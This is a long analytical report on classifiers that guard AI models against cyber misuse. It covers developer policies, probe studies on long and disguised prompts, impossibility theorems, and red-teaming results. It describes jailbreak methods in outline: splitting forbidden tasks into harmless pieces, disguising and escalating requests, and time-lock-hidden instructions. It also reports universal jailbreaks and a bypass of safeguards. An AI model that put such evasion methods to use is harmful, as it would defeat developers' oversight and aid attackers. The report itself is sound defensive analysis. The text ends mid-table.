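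Cybersecurity requests can be hard to separate because an attacker can split a harmful task into harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something forbidden. Its example is ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, whose functions can each be harmless on their own. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time cannot detect the plan. The attacker must know how the pieces fit together, so this approach is least useful to novices, who need the most help. Linder and colleagues treat splitting requests as both a theoretical and a practical problem, and cite GTG-1002, a cyberattack in which the attackers disguised their intent and divided the work into small requests.

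Laboratory work also consists of ordinary steps, as Fable 5's refusals showed. The bigger difference may be how quickly an attacker learns whether an answer is any good. An attacker can run an exploit against their own copy of the target and know almost immediately, whereas testing a biological protocol takes materials, a laboratory and a lot of time. This matters because the case for tolerating partial leaks in biology rests on the assumption that novices can't check their answers.

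Sharma and colleagues' calculation shows how much rests on that assumption. With a 0.77 chance of completing each step, their novice got through fifty steps about twice in a million attempts. Now suppose the attacker can see when a step has failed and try again, with an independent chance each time. With three tries per step, the chance of completing all fifty is:

(1 − 0.23³)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.54

If each try has a 50 per cent chance of working and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is about 97 per cent. Real retries aren't independent, since a model may keep failing for the same reason, and an attacker can't test an attack on a power station as easily as one on a web application. Still, unreliable help is much more useful to someone who can test it, so a cyber classifier that lets through occasional good answers gives less protection than a biology classifier that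 does the same.

Finally, weaker models already provide some of the help. Anthropic says it wants to block Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, and to allow it to find the rest. This is sensible, because blocking help that an attacker can get from another model achieves little. But it means that the same request can go from forbidden to permitted when another company releases a new model. And when someone asks for a review of a large program, both the user and the classifier may be unable to predict whether its flaws are easy or hard to find.

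### Can a developer get round the problem?

Many cybersecurity requests are easier to separate than the login example suggests. Anthropic prohibits using Fable 5 to build ransomware and counts installing security patches as benign, and a classifier can often recognise either from the text. It can therefore catch some attackers with little downside and leave many defenders alone. These clear cases don't help it judge requests about penetration testing or exploit development, however. Some prohibited uses are also less clear-cut than ransomware. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise evading security software and moving data out of a network, but it forbids help with both because the potential harm is so great.

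More context can reduce the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if two groups differ at all, D for a collection of independent samples from one of them approaches 1 as the collection grows. For instance, suppose 70 per cent of attackers' messages and 30 per cent of defenders' messages contain a suspicious feature. D is then 0.4 for one message, 0.80 for ten and 0.93 for twenty. An owner testing a login service may well mention source code, colleagues and a deadline for fixing the flaws, while an intruder is more likely to move on to stealing data.

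However, messages in a real conversation are not independent. An intruder who pretends to be the owner will keep pretending, so after the first few messages the rest may add almost no information. If the imitation is perfect, D stays at zero however long the conversation lasts. An attacker can also start a new conversation or open another account, and the classifier then loses the earlier context. Longer context probably helps a lot against careless attackers but much less against careful ones.

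A developer could also judge requests by their technical content instead of the user's intent. Linder and colleagues recommend this because models are too easily swayed by what users say about themselves. In their tests, three leading models refused one request but complied with another that differed only in its introduction and asked for identical actions. Their framework ignores such introductions and rates a request by how much of an attack the answer would complete, how harmful the attack would be, how much expertise the answer contains, how much it would help defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it.

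Two of their test requests are about making software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a certain kind of network device. Administrators do this fairly often on Windows, and it takes little skill. Legitimate users seldom need it on the network device, where a successful attack would also be harder to detect. Older classifications of hacking techniques put both requests in the same category, but this framework treats the one about the network device as riskier. Linder and colleagues also suggest that the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than the frequency of legitimate use alone. This is very close to the comparison that the best possible detector makes. The framework can therefore help a developer get nearer to the limit set by D, but not past it, because it gives the same rating to an owner and an intruder who send the same request. Automating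 the ratings is also an unsolved problem, since human experts made them and did not always agree.

The bluntest option is to block the whole topic, so that the classifier only has to recognise a subject, as it does with nerve agents. A classifier that blocks all exploit development can have high recall for that activity, but it also stops nearly everyone who does it for a living. The limit still holds, because recall and the false-positive rate rise together. Anthropic has chosen roughly this course for high-risk work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to restrict access to known users, whose identity would add information that the text lacks. A developer can therefore build a robust cyber classifier despite the overlap between attackers and defenders, but not one that also avoids obstructing legitimate security workers.

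### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several authors have argued that perfect filtering is mathematically impossible. None of their theorems compares cybersecurity with biology, and the obstacles they identify are different from the one that makes it hard to tell a system's owner from an intruder.

Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which concerns what an algorithm can work out about the behaviour of programs. If a checker could tell whether any given program ever does something harmful, it could also tell whether any calculation finishes. One could write a program that carries out a harmless calculation and then does the harmful thing, and run the checker on it. The program is harmful only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell whether every program finishes, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

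Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any possible text, and no algorithm can decide which texts a policy forbids, every filter will be wrong about infinitely many texts. This doesn't mean that real filters make many mistakes, because those texts may be so improbable that they hardly ever occur. For any policy and any error rate above zero, there is a filter that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted answers less often than that rate. It allows only the permitted answers on a finite list of likely ones, although there is no general method for drawing up the list. Real models also produce answers of limited length, for which a perfect filter exists in principle.

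Amer and colleagues identify another way around the theorem. A monitor that can observe and stop every action of a running program can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. This could be valuable where the developer controls the machine an agent works on, but it offers no protection once an attacker has copied an exploit to their own machine.

Rice's theorem does not show that cybersecurity requests are harder to separate than biology requests. The theorem is about programs, and knowing exactly what a program does would not reveal whether the person running it has permission. A system's owner and an intruder could use the same testing program, and a perfect checker of program behaviour would give the same result for both.

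A second theorem by Glukhov and colleagues does cover answers of limited length. They assume that a model can encode its answer in any way the user asks and the user can decode it. Any harmless-looking answer might then be a forbidden one in encoded form, so a filter that checks only answers must block all of them or none. Classifiers now in use have access to more than the answer. An exchange classifier also checks the prompt, where the user may have asked for the encoding, and a probe checks the model's internal activity, which Glukhov and colleagues leave out of their analysis. They expect filters that check both prompt and answer to remain vulnerable to attackers who assemble forbidden material from permitted pieces.

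*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that are much faster than the model they protect. Its proof uses cryptographic time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. An attacker hides a harmful instruction this way in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and obey, but the filter does not. In this case D could be large, because an observer with enough computing power could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, even though the filter can't.

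This is relevant to designs whose first stage is a classifier that needs little computation, but the theorem shows only that some models with this weakness exist. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. Their result for prompts also assumes a filter without access to the model's internal workings, so it does not apply directly to probes. Their related theorem about filtering answers holds even for filters that use more computation than the model, but it too relies on a specially constructed model and measure of harm. Neither argument depends on whether the hidden instruction concerns biology or cybersecurity.

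*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) makes the broadest claim, that for any set of guardrails, some prompt will get past them. Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adapts Kurt Gödel's proof that some true statements cannot be proved within a given system of rules. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published Vassilev's proof, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*.

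Vassilev's proof supports a weaker conclusion. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the shortest program that could print a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. Vassilev also takes that prompt from the set the policy already blocks, and he does not show how a failure to prove the statement would let the prompt through. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample to the broad claim. Amer and colleagues give a less trivial one, in which a simple program perfectly enforces a ban on a fixed list of phrases.

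Vassilev's practical advice, which does not depend on the theorem, is to search constantly for new jailbreaks and update the guardrails to stop them. Help Net Security reports that the aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have. An imperfect classifier can meet that standard, but developers have to measure the resources an attack requires separately for biology and for cybersecurity.

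## Where do developers draw the line in cybersecurity, and how do they enforce it?

### Anthropic's four categories

An imperfect classifier can still make an attacker's work harder, but someone must first decide what it should block. Anthropic's policy for Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers, published in July 2026, sorts requests into four categories, mainly by how much an activity helps attackers compared with defenders.

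| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system; hiding an intrusion from security software | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; exploit development; breaking out of a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
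| Benign | Installing patches; analysing logs; reverse engineering malware | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

The policy covers hacking, not online crime in general. It excludes fraud without malware, cheating at games and theft from cryptocurrency wallets, although Anthropic has separate classifiers for some topics like these.

Anthropic puts defence evasion, which means keeping security software from noticing an intrusion, on its prohibited list with ransomware, even though security teams practise it to test their own alarms. This could affect those teams for a long time, because Anthropic expects to block high-risk dual-use work only until it has better controls on who gets access, but has said only that it may add or remove items from the prohibited list.

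Reverse engineering malware, which means taking it apart to learn how it works, counts as benign, but modifying or debugging it is prohibited. An analyst may have to repair a sample or disable part of it before watching it run on an isolated machine, and in a transcript that can look like someone fixing their own malware. By October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page for security professionals, warned that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the generally available models. Analysts therefore can't rely on the July list, perhaps because Anthropic changed the policy or perhaps because the classifiers never matched it.

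### The safety margin

The outcome of low-risk dual-use requests is the hardest for users to predict. This category overlaps considerably with the safety margin, the band of probably benign requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It knew this would frustrate users but wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available.

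A wide margin also protects against some jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak disguises requests and so lowers the classifier's score by 0.2 (the numbers are invented). If the threshold is 0.6, a harmful request that would have scored 0.7 now scores 0.5 and gets through. If the threshold is 0.3, the classifier still blocks that request, and the jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored between 0.3 and 0.5, most of which are probably harmless. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor when it unlocks little beyond the requests in the margin.

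The lower threshold would not stop a jailbreak that reduced the same request's score by 0.5. Legitimate users whose requests fall inside the band also lose access, even when no one is attacking.

### Vulnerabilities that other models can find

Anthropic classes finding a vulnerability as low-risk dual use if other widely available models can find the same flaw, and as high-risk dual use if they can't. It allows the low-risk cases, arguing that defenders gain more than attackers when researchers report flaws responsibly, a view the US government has long shared. But attackers can turn a published flaw or a patch into an exploit, so Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically.

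Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would give an attacker nothing new. As other models improve, Anthropic has to know what its competitors' models can find and retrain or readjust its classifier to keep the line up to date.

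Anthropic did not apply the rule strictly in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same ones. Under the capability rule, Fable 5 should therefore have been allowed to identify them too, and Anthropic itself described the work as routine defence. But the US government had put export controls on the model after learning of the report. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour, and accepted more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. The rule describes where Anthropic would like to draw the line, but the safety margin lets it block more than the rule requires when it is under pressure.

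### How Anthropic enforces the policy

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the same two-stage design as the company's latest system against weapons, with a probe doing the screening. Anthropic built the cybersecurity training data from conversations that broke the policy. It added variants that imitate the jailbreaks it worries about most, then attacked the classifiers with automated red-teaming and trained them on the results. SC Media reported similar methods when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic also weighted the data towards long agent tasks, which it thinks could enable widespread abuse.

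The fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 leaves users with a model that is much less capable of developing exploits. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, on known Firefox crashes with safeguards switched off. It produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with 22 for Opus 4.8.

### OpenAI: one monitor design, two policies

OpenAI uses the same monitor design for biology and cybersecurity. Its GPT-5.6 family consists of Sol, the most capable model, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI trains all three to refuse prohibited requests, and then adds these checks:

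1. In higher-risk uses of Sol and Terra, an activation classifier trained for that particular model pauses the answer if it detects signs of harmful content. A separate check then decides whether to block the answer or let it continue.
2. Topical classifiers scan every conversation for biology or cybersecurity. Sol and Terra have some that use activations and some that OpenAI updated from earlier models, and a flag from any of them sends the conversation on. Luna has only the updated kind.
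3. A "safety reasoner", a language model trained for this job, works out where the answer falls in a written taxonomy of threats, if anywhere, and blocks it if it counts as high-risk.
4. Other systems track accounts over time. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together, for example, can lead to a manual review, stricter blocking or a ban.

Cybersecurity has a separate taxonomy from biology and chemistry. In biology and chemistry, the extra restrictions cover particular kinds of laboratory help, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or scaling up a restricted process. In cybersecurity, OpenAI allows debugging, teaching and "human-led" searches for vulnerabilities, but prohibits long, largely autonomous vulnerability research and chained attacks on other people's live systems.

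OpenAI's cyber policy depends heavily on how much of the work the model does by itself. OpenAI reasons that its models are better at finding and fixing flaws than at attacking well-defended targets unaided, so broad access currently helps defenders more than attackers. It most wants to prevent an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw that lets malware spread by itself through widely used software, and a multi-billion-dollar attack on international banking. It also wants to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended systems.

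This criterion is easier to check than authorisation, because a monitor can detect how many steps the model has taken and whether a person is directing them. But it may allow an attacker who works more slowly and directs each step personally, and it may block a company that wants to check thousands of its own programs automatically. OpenAI partly accepts the first problem, because it aims to make malicious use at scale harder, and it offers verified access to address the second.

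The shared design performed worse in cybersecurity: on difficult cases that experts had checked, the complete system had a recall of 80.6 per cent, compared with 94.8 per cent in biology. The cases differed between the domains and OpenAI chose them to be hard, so neither figure estimates recall in ordinary use. Still, one would expect such a gap if cyber misuse is harder to tell from legitimate work. OpenAI has also become stricter. It says that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and that benign users will notice.

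### Long and disguised requests to Gemini

Cyber misuse can also be hard to detect because a programmer may give a model an entire codebase in which a single sentence is the harmful request. Kramár and colleagues tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, could detect such requests. The study covered only users' inputs, including earlier turns of a conversation, and did not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway through.

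Cybersecurity experts labelled the short attack prompts and benign "hard negatives", such as questions about how the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax worked. The researchers also generated conversations that begin innocently and turn malicious, and similar ones that stay innocent. To make long prompts, they surrounded short requests with public code, and the benign ones averaged over 900,000 tokens. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, because training on very long ones cost 22 times as much.

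Several probes that worked on short prompts failed on long ones. The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose it flags a prompt when the average is above zero, and that a prompt contains 50 harmful tokens scoring +5 each, while the harmless tokens score −1 each. If the prompt is 200 tokens long, the average is +0.5 and the probe flags it. If it is 900,000 tokens long, the harmful tokens barely affect the average, which is about −0.9997, and the probe misses them.

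Using only the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution but creates false alarms. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score by accident, and the accidents are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has this chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise. Their probe computes an average over each run of ten tokens, using learned weights, and takes the highest average. Ten harmful tokens in a row are enough to trigger it, however long the prompt is, but a single odd token usually isn't. These are the results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

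| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long benign prompts flagged | Escalating conversations missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Highest ten-token average (chosen) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
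| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe largely solves the problem of long prompts, handling them about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. But the chosen probe misses 25% of conversations that gradually turn malicious and more than 40% of attacks that another Gemini model rewrote to disguise them.

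The probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens catches nearly all of both, but it also flags an unacceptable share of benign traffic: 44 per cent of long coding prompts and 70 per cent of conversations about security. The chosen probe is much more selective, but it still flags 6.7 per cent of short hard negatives, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts, so security workers would get almost ten times as many false alarms as ordinary programmers.

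When the chosen probe classified the clear cases and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the uncertain 8 per cent, the pair made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the error bars are wide. Google has since added probes to Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt, and that the domain is far from robust.

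### From Opus 4.7 to the newest Claude models

Anthropic has moved its boundary several times since April 2026. That month it gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself. Anthropic's probes monitored three categories of use, according to *Section 3*, hugobowne's summary of the model's system card. Two weeks later Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to everyone. The technology blog jcmunera called this the company's first public test of the controls it would need to release Mythos-level abilities widely.

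AllThings.How reports that Opus 4.7's safeguards blocked prohibited and high-risk cyber uses, and that Anthropic had also reduced some of the model's offensive abilities during training. Reducing these abilities gives attackers less to gain from a jailbreak, but it also makes the model less useful to penetration testers, including those allowed to use it without the blocks.

Anthropic later gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8 because, it said, Sonnet 5 was much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5. Fable 5 needed stricter safeguards because it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at its release on 9 June. Prohibited and high-risk uses remained off limits, and the wider safety margin also blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs about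 as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because of the fallback.

Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic kept Fable 5's cyber policy for it, except that it let every user search for vulnerabilities in source code, the code that programmers write. The classifiers still blocked searches in compiled binaries, the version that computers run. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's reasoning was that finding bugs in source code is a core part of writing secure software, while looking for them in binaries is more often an attacker's technique.

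A classifier can easily detect whether a user has supplied source code or only a binary, so this line is much easier to enforce than one based on permission. But it is only a rough guide to intent. An attacker can download the source code of open-source software, and a company checking a program it has bought may have only the binary.

The exception was large because Opus 5 finds flaws nearly as well as Mythos 5. In Anthropic's test on 228 open-source projects, with safeguards off, Opus 5 produced at least a memory-related crash on 79.4 per cent of targets, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5 and 38.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was still better at exploitation, producing 13 complete exploits to Opus 5's four.

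Anthropic's rule restricts a model only from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. Judged by crash rate, Opus 5 can find almost all the flaws in source code that Fable 5 can, so Opus 5's release removed most of the rule's justification for stopping Fable 5 from finding them. The crash rate doesn't show how hard each flaw was to find, however, and Fable 5 may still be better at finding the most difficult ones.

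SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85 per cent less often than Fable 5's. thezvi concludes that the two sets of classifiers aren't very similar. If source-code searches alone account for the drop, they must have made up most of what Fable 5 blocked. Otherwise, Anthropic also narrowed the safety margin, which would fit SecurityWeek's description of the newer classifiers as tuned to be less restrictive. Which explanation is right matters for judging the classifiers' robustness, because a narrower margin gives less protection against jailbreaks.

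By October 2026, Anthropic's newest models included Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the more restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says that anyone may use its generally available models to review code for security, triage alerts, patch known flaws and find vulnerabilities in "your own source code". The classifiers may still interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation (checking whether a suspected flaw can be exploited). Anthropic offers three levels of verified access for such work. Limiting vulnerability searches to a user's own code again raises the question of permission, because source code seldom shows whether the person submitting it owns it.

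### What carried over from biology

Much of the engineering carried over to cybersecurity. Anthropic says it modelled its cyber classifiers on the constitutional classifiers it built against weapons, and OpenAI uses one monitor design for both domains. Developers also follow the same routine of generating attacks, retraining and adjusting a safety margin. They had to adapt the classifiers to long agent sessions and very long prompts, but Kramár and colleagues' work on length suggests that this is an ordinary, solvable engineering problem.

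Anthropic's early constitution for chemical weapons could take its forbidden substances from an international treaty, but no comparable list exists for hacking, so developers had to write their cybersecurity policies almost from scratch. Anthropic weighs the benefit to attackers against the benefit to defenders and compares its model with others, while OpenAI also considers how much of the work a person directs. People can reasonably disagree about all these judgements, and the answers change as models improve.

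Biology policies also change. Anthropic (2026) says on its Transparency Hub that Opus 5.5's biology safeguards are broader than those of the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and also restrict some dual-use research. But when Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August, it kept the block on dual-use work. With Opus 5, by contrast, Anthropic allowed an activity that it regards as dual use, in a model almost as skilled as its most restricted one.

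Every such change also limits what earlier tests can prove. The classifiers that red-teamers attacked on Fable 5 in June had a different boundary, with a wider margin, than Opus 5's had in July.

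## Do cyber classifiers withstand expert attack?

### Recall in the two domains

The GPT-5.6 models allow the closest like-for-like comparison between biology and cybersecurity, because the same monitor design covers both. On the difficult test cases, the complete system missed nearly four times as large a share in cybersecurity as in biology. OpenAI also reports separate figures for users' prompts and the model's answers.

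| Recall on difficult cases | Biology | Cybersecurity | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% | 12.8 |
| Answers | 89.7% | 79.8% | 9.9 |
| Complete system | 94.8% | 80.6% | 14.2 |

OpenAI doesn't explain how the two checks combine. Presumably both see the same cases, and the system catches a case if either check flags it. If so, the prompt check adds much more in biology, where it catches about half of the 10.3 per cent of cases that the answer check misses. In cybersecurity, the answer check misses 20.2 per cent of cases, and the prompt check catches only about one in 25 of those. This could be because some cyber misuse reads like ordinary work from beginning to end, or because the two checks share a blind spot that better training could remove.

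The gap could also come from the test cases. Each set mixes borderline or plausibly high-risk conversations from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators particularly want the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples. OpenAI does not publish the proportions. A monitor that catches 98 per cent of clear cases and 70 per cent of borderline ones in both domains would score about 95 per cent on a set where one case in nine is borderline, and about 80 per cent on a set where five in eight are. So a monitor that is equally good in both domains could produce OpenAI's results.

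Other tests of the same model show how much the results depend on the choice of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, of whether OpenAI's safeguards refused a set of harmful biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 per cent of them. That is 28.6 points below the monitor's recall on OpenAI's own biology cases, a difference twice as large as the gap between the two domains. SecureBio may disagree with OpenAI about which requests should be refused, and it noted that the answers that got through varied in risk.

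The order of the domains reverses when the monitors are left out and only the model's own refusals count. OpenAI then gives Sol a safety score of 0.981 on cyber cases from real traffic and 0.943 on severe biology cases. The 14-point gap in recall is therefore only weak evidence that cyber misuse is harder to catch, and we can infer little from it about how the monitor performs when someone sets out to defeat it.

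### The UK institute's attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has repeatedly attacked OpenAI's cyber safeguards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks where the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration fault in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards were effective.

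GPT-5.5 had abilities that would be useful to an attacker who bypassed its safeguards. In separate tests, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in two of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. No defenders were watching the simulated network, so the result applies best to poorly protected organisations.

OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6, but the institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. OpenAI reports that some let the model do long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbroken model also appeared to keep its full ability on public hacking benchmarks.

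OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. Its record supports this expectation, since it found another jailbreak after each round of fixes. If many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, blocking one does little to hinder the next attacker. It would be a better sign of progress if each new jailbreak took longer to find than the last, but OpenAI doesn't report times for each round. It says only that, across all rounds, jailbreaks were "often developed within hours".

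The institute's researchers knew the exact wording of the policy, could read the reasoning of the model that enforces it, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. No criminal would get this help; an outsider usually learns only that an answer has stopped, and OpenAI may restrict or ban an account that keeps trying. The same jailbreaks would probably have taken an outsider much longer to find, though nobody has measured the difference. Testing with this access can show that a weakness exists and roughly how hard it is to find with good information, but not how long the system would withstand a gang working from ordinary accounts.

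OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 rounds gives no biology finding, which would be the most important result for comparing the two fields. It also doesn't specify whether the institute attacked the biology safeguards. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI asked the institute to look for universal jailbreaks of the biology safeguards and gave it prototypes, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and internal guidance on biological misuse. The institute could also read the safety monitors' reasoning and have certain protections switched off.

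If the institute had broken GPT-5.6's biology safeguards just as quickly, the cyber results would point to a general weakness against well-informed experts rather than one specific to cybersecurity. This is plausible because outside experts with automated tools also broke one of Anthropic's two-stage weapons classifiers.

### OpenAI's automated search

OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. It tested whether a jailbreak was universal and left the model's skills intact by applying it to CyberGym, a benchmark of real-world security tasks for AI agents. Each attempt could involve hundreds of tool calls, so a jailbreak had to keep working throughout a long session.

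OpenAI gives these results for the best universal jailbreak it found:

| Condition | CyberGym tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, before fixes | 10.0% |
| With the jailbreak, blocking on, after fixes | 0% |

Even before the fixes, the jailbroken model solved only about an eighth as many tasks with the blocking system as without it. But an attacker with many possible targets may need only one success. If each target gave an independent 10 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty would succeed against at least one about 88 per cent of the time.

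The 0 per cent figure applies to that jailbreak after OpenAI had studied it and built defences against it. OpenAI gives no figure for the next best attack, and the UK institute's researchers found others. The search therefore improved the safeguards but did not establish how strong they had become.

The model also kept almost all of its ability after this jailbreak. By contrast, two attacks on Anthropic's weapons classifiers sharply reduced Claude Opus 4's scores on hard science questions. Such losses give the defender some protection even after a jailbreak succeeds, but OpenAI's result shows that a cyber defender can't count on them. The difference may be due to the newer model rather than the subject. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) cites recent research suggesting that the loss disappears as models become more capable.

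Four private firms also spent more than a month attacking GPT-5.6, starting on 3 June 2026. They had much the same access as the UK institute. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch, but it doesn't say how many universal jailbreaks there were or break the results down by domain.

### Fable 5 before launch

Anthropic reports a much better result for Claude Fable 5. In the weeks before its release in June 2026, the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued when a reported bypass led the government to restrict the model, none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic uses the term for a method that gets past the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of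 cyber abilities.

A public bug bounty contributed about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. SC Media reports that participants found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. The result looks similar to that of red-teaming Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers, which found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one. However, the non-universal jailbreaks are not equivalent, because a high-risk jailbreak had to work on most of the test questions, while a task-specific one needs to work on only one task.

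The bounty's participants found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a steady rate of one every 334 hours, participants would still find none in that time about 5 per cent of the time. They would very probably have found any jailbreak much easier to find than that. The result is therefore strong evidence that these participants could not have broken Fable 5 in an afternoon. It doesn't show how long a specialist team with the institute's access would need. Neither does Anthropic's total of "thousands of hours", because it combines testers of very different skill and access.

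Anthropic also ran automated attacks in which an attacker had up to 400 turns to get the model to perform an offensive task and could try again after a block. The attacks succeeded 5.4 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6 per cent of the time against the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic points out that most tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and that it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. The comparison at least suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were much better than Opus 4.8's.

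Some of that improvement came from Fable 5's stricter policy and wider safety margin. In the same statement, Anthropic acknowledges that many users found the safeguards too broad. OpenAI's policy for GPT-5.6 permitted more security work, so what an attacker wanted was closer to what the policy already allowed. This may account for part of the difference between the two models' records. If so, Fable 5 shows that a developer can make a cyber classifier hard to break by blocking a good deal of legitimate use. That is a weaker achievement than that of the biology classifiers, which were robust with a refusal rate of only 0.05 per cent.

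Anthropic describes breaking its safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" in the model's system card, and it predicts in its June statement that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It plans to make universal jailbreaks very expensive, keep cheaper ones narrow and use monitoring to shut down any that succeed. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days for this monitoring, although it says the policy has hurt it somewhat with customers.

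### The same attacks on four developers' models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests are hard to compare because each company chose its own testers and rules. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published a comparison by Timm and colleagues that applied the same set of attacks to models from four developers. It covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

The researchers started with 67 components of known jailbreaks, which can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. They tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half of the requests stated a harmful aim openly. The other half asked for technical details that have little or no legitimate use, a judgment two experts checked for each request.

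Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so Timm and colleagues used three rounds. To reach the third, a combination had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The third round used all 72 requests, and they counted a combination as a universal jailbreak for that domain if it worked on at least 75 per cent of them. The table shows how many combinations were universal in at least one domain. The costs are for random searches with FAR.AI's own tools, and the figure for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

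| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
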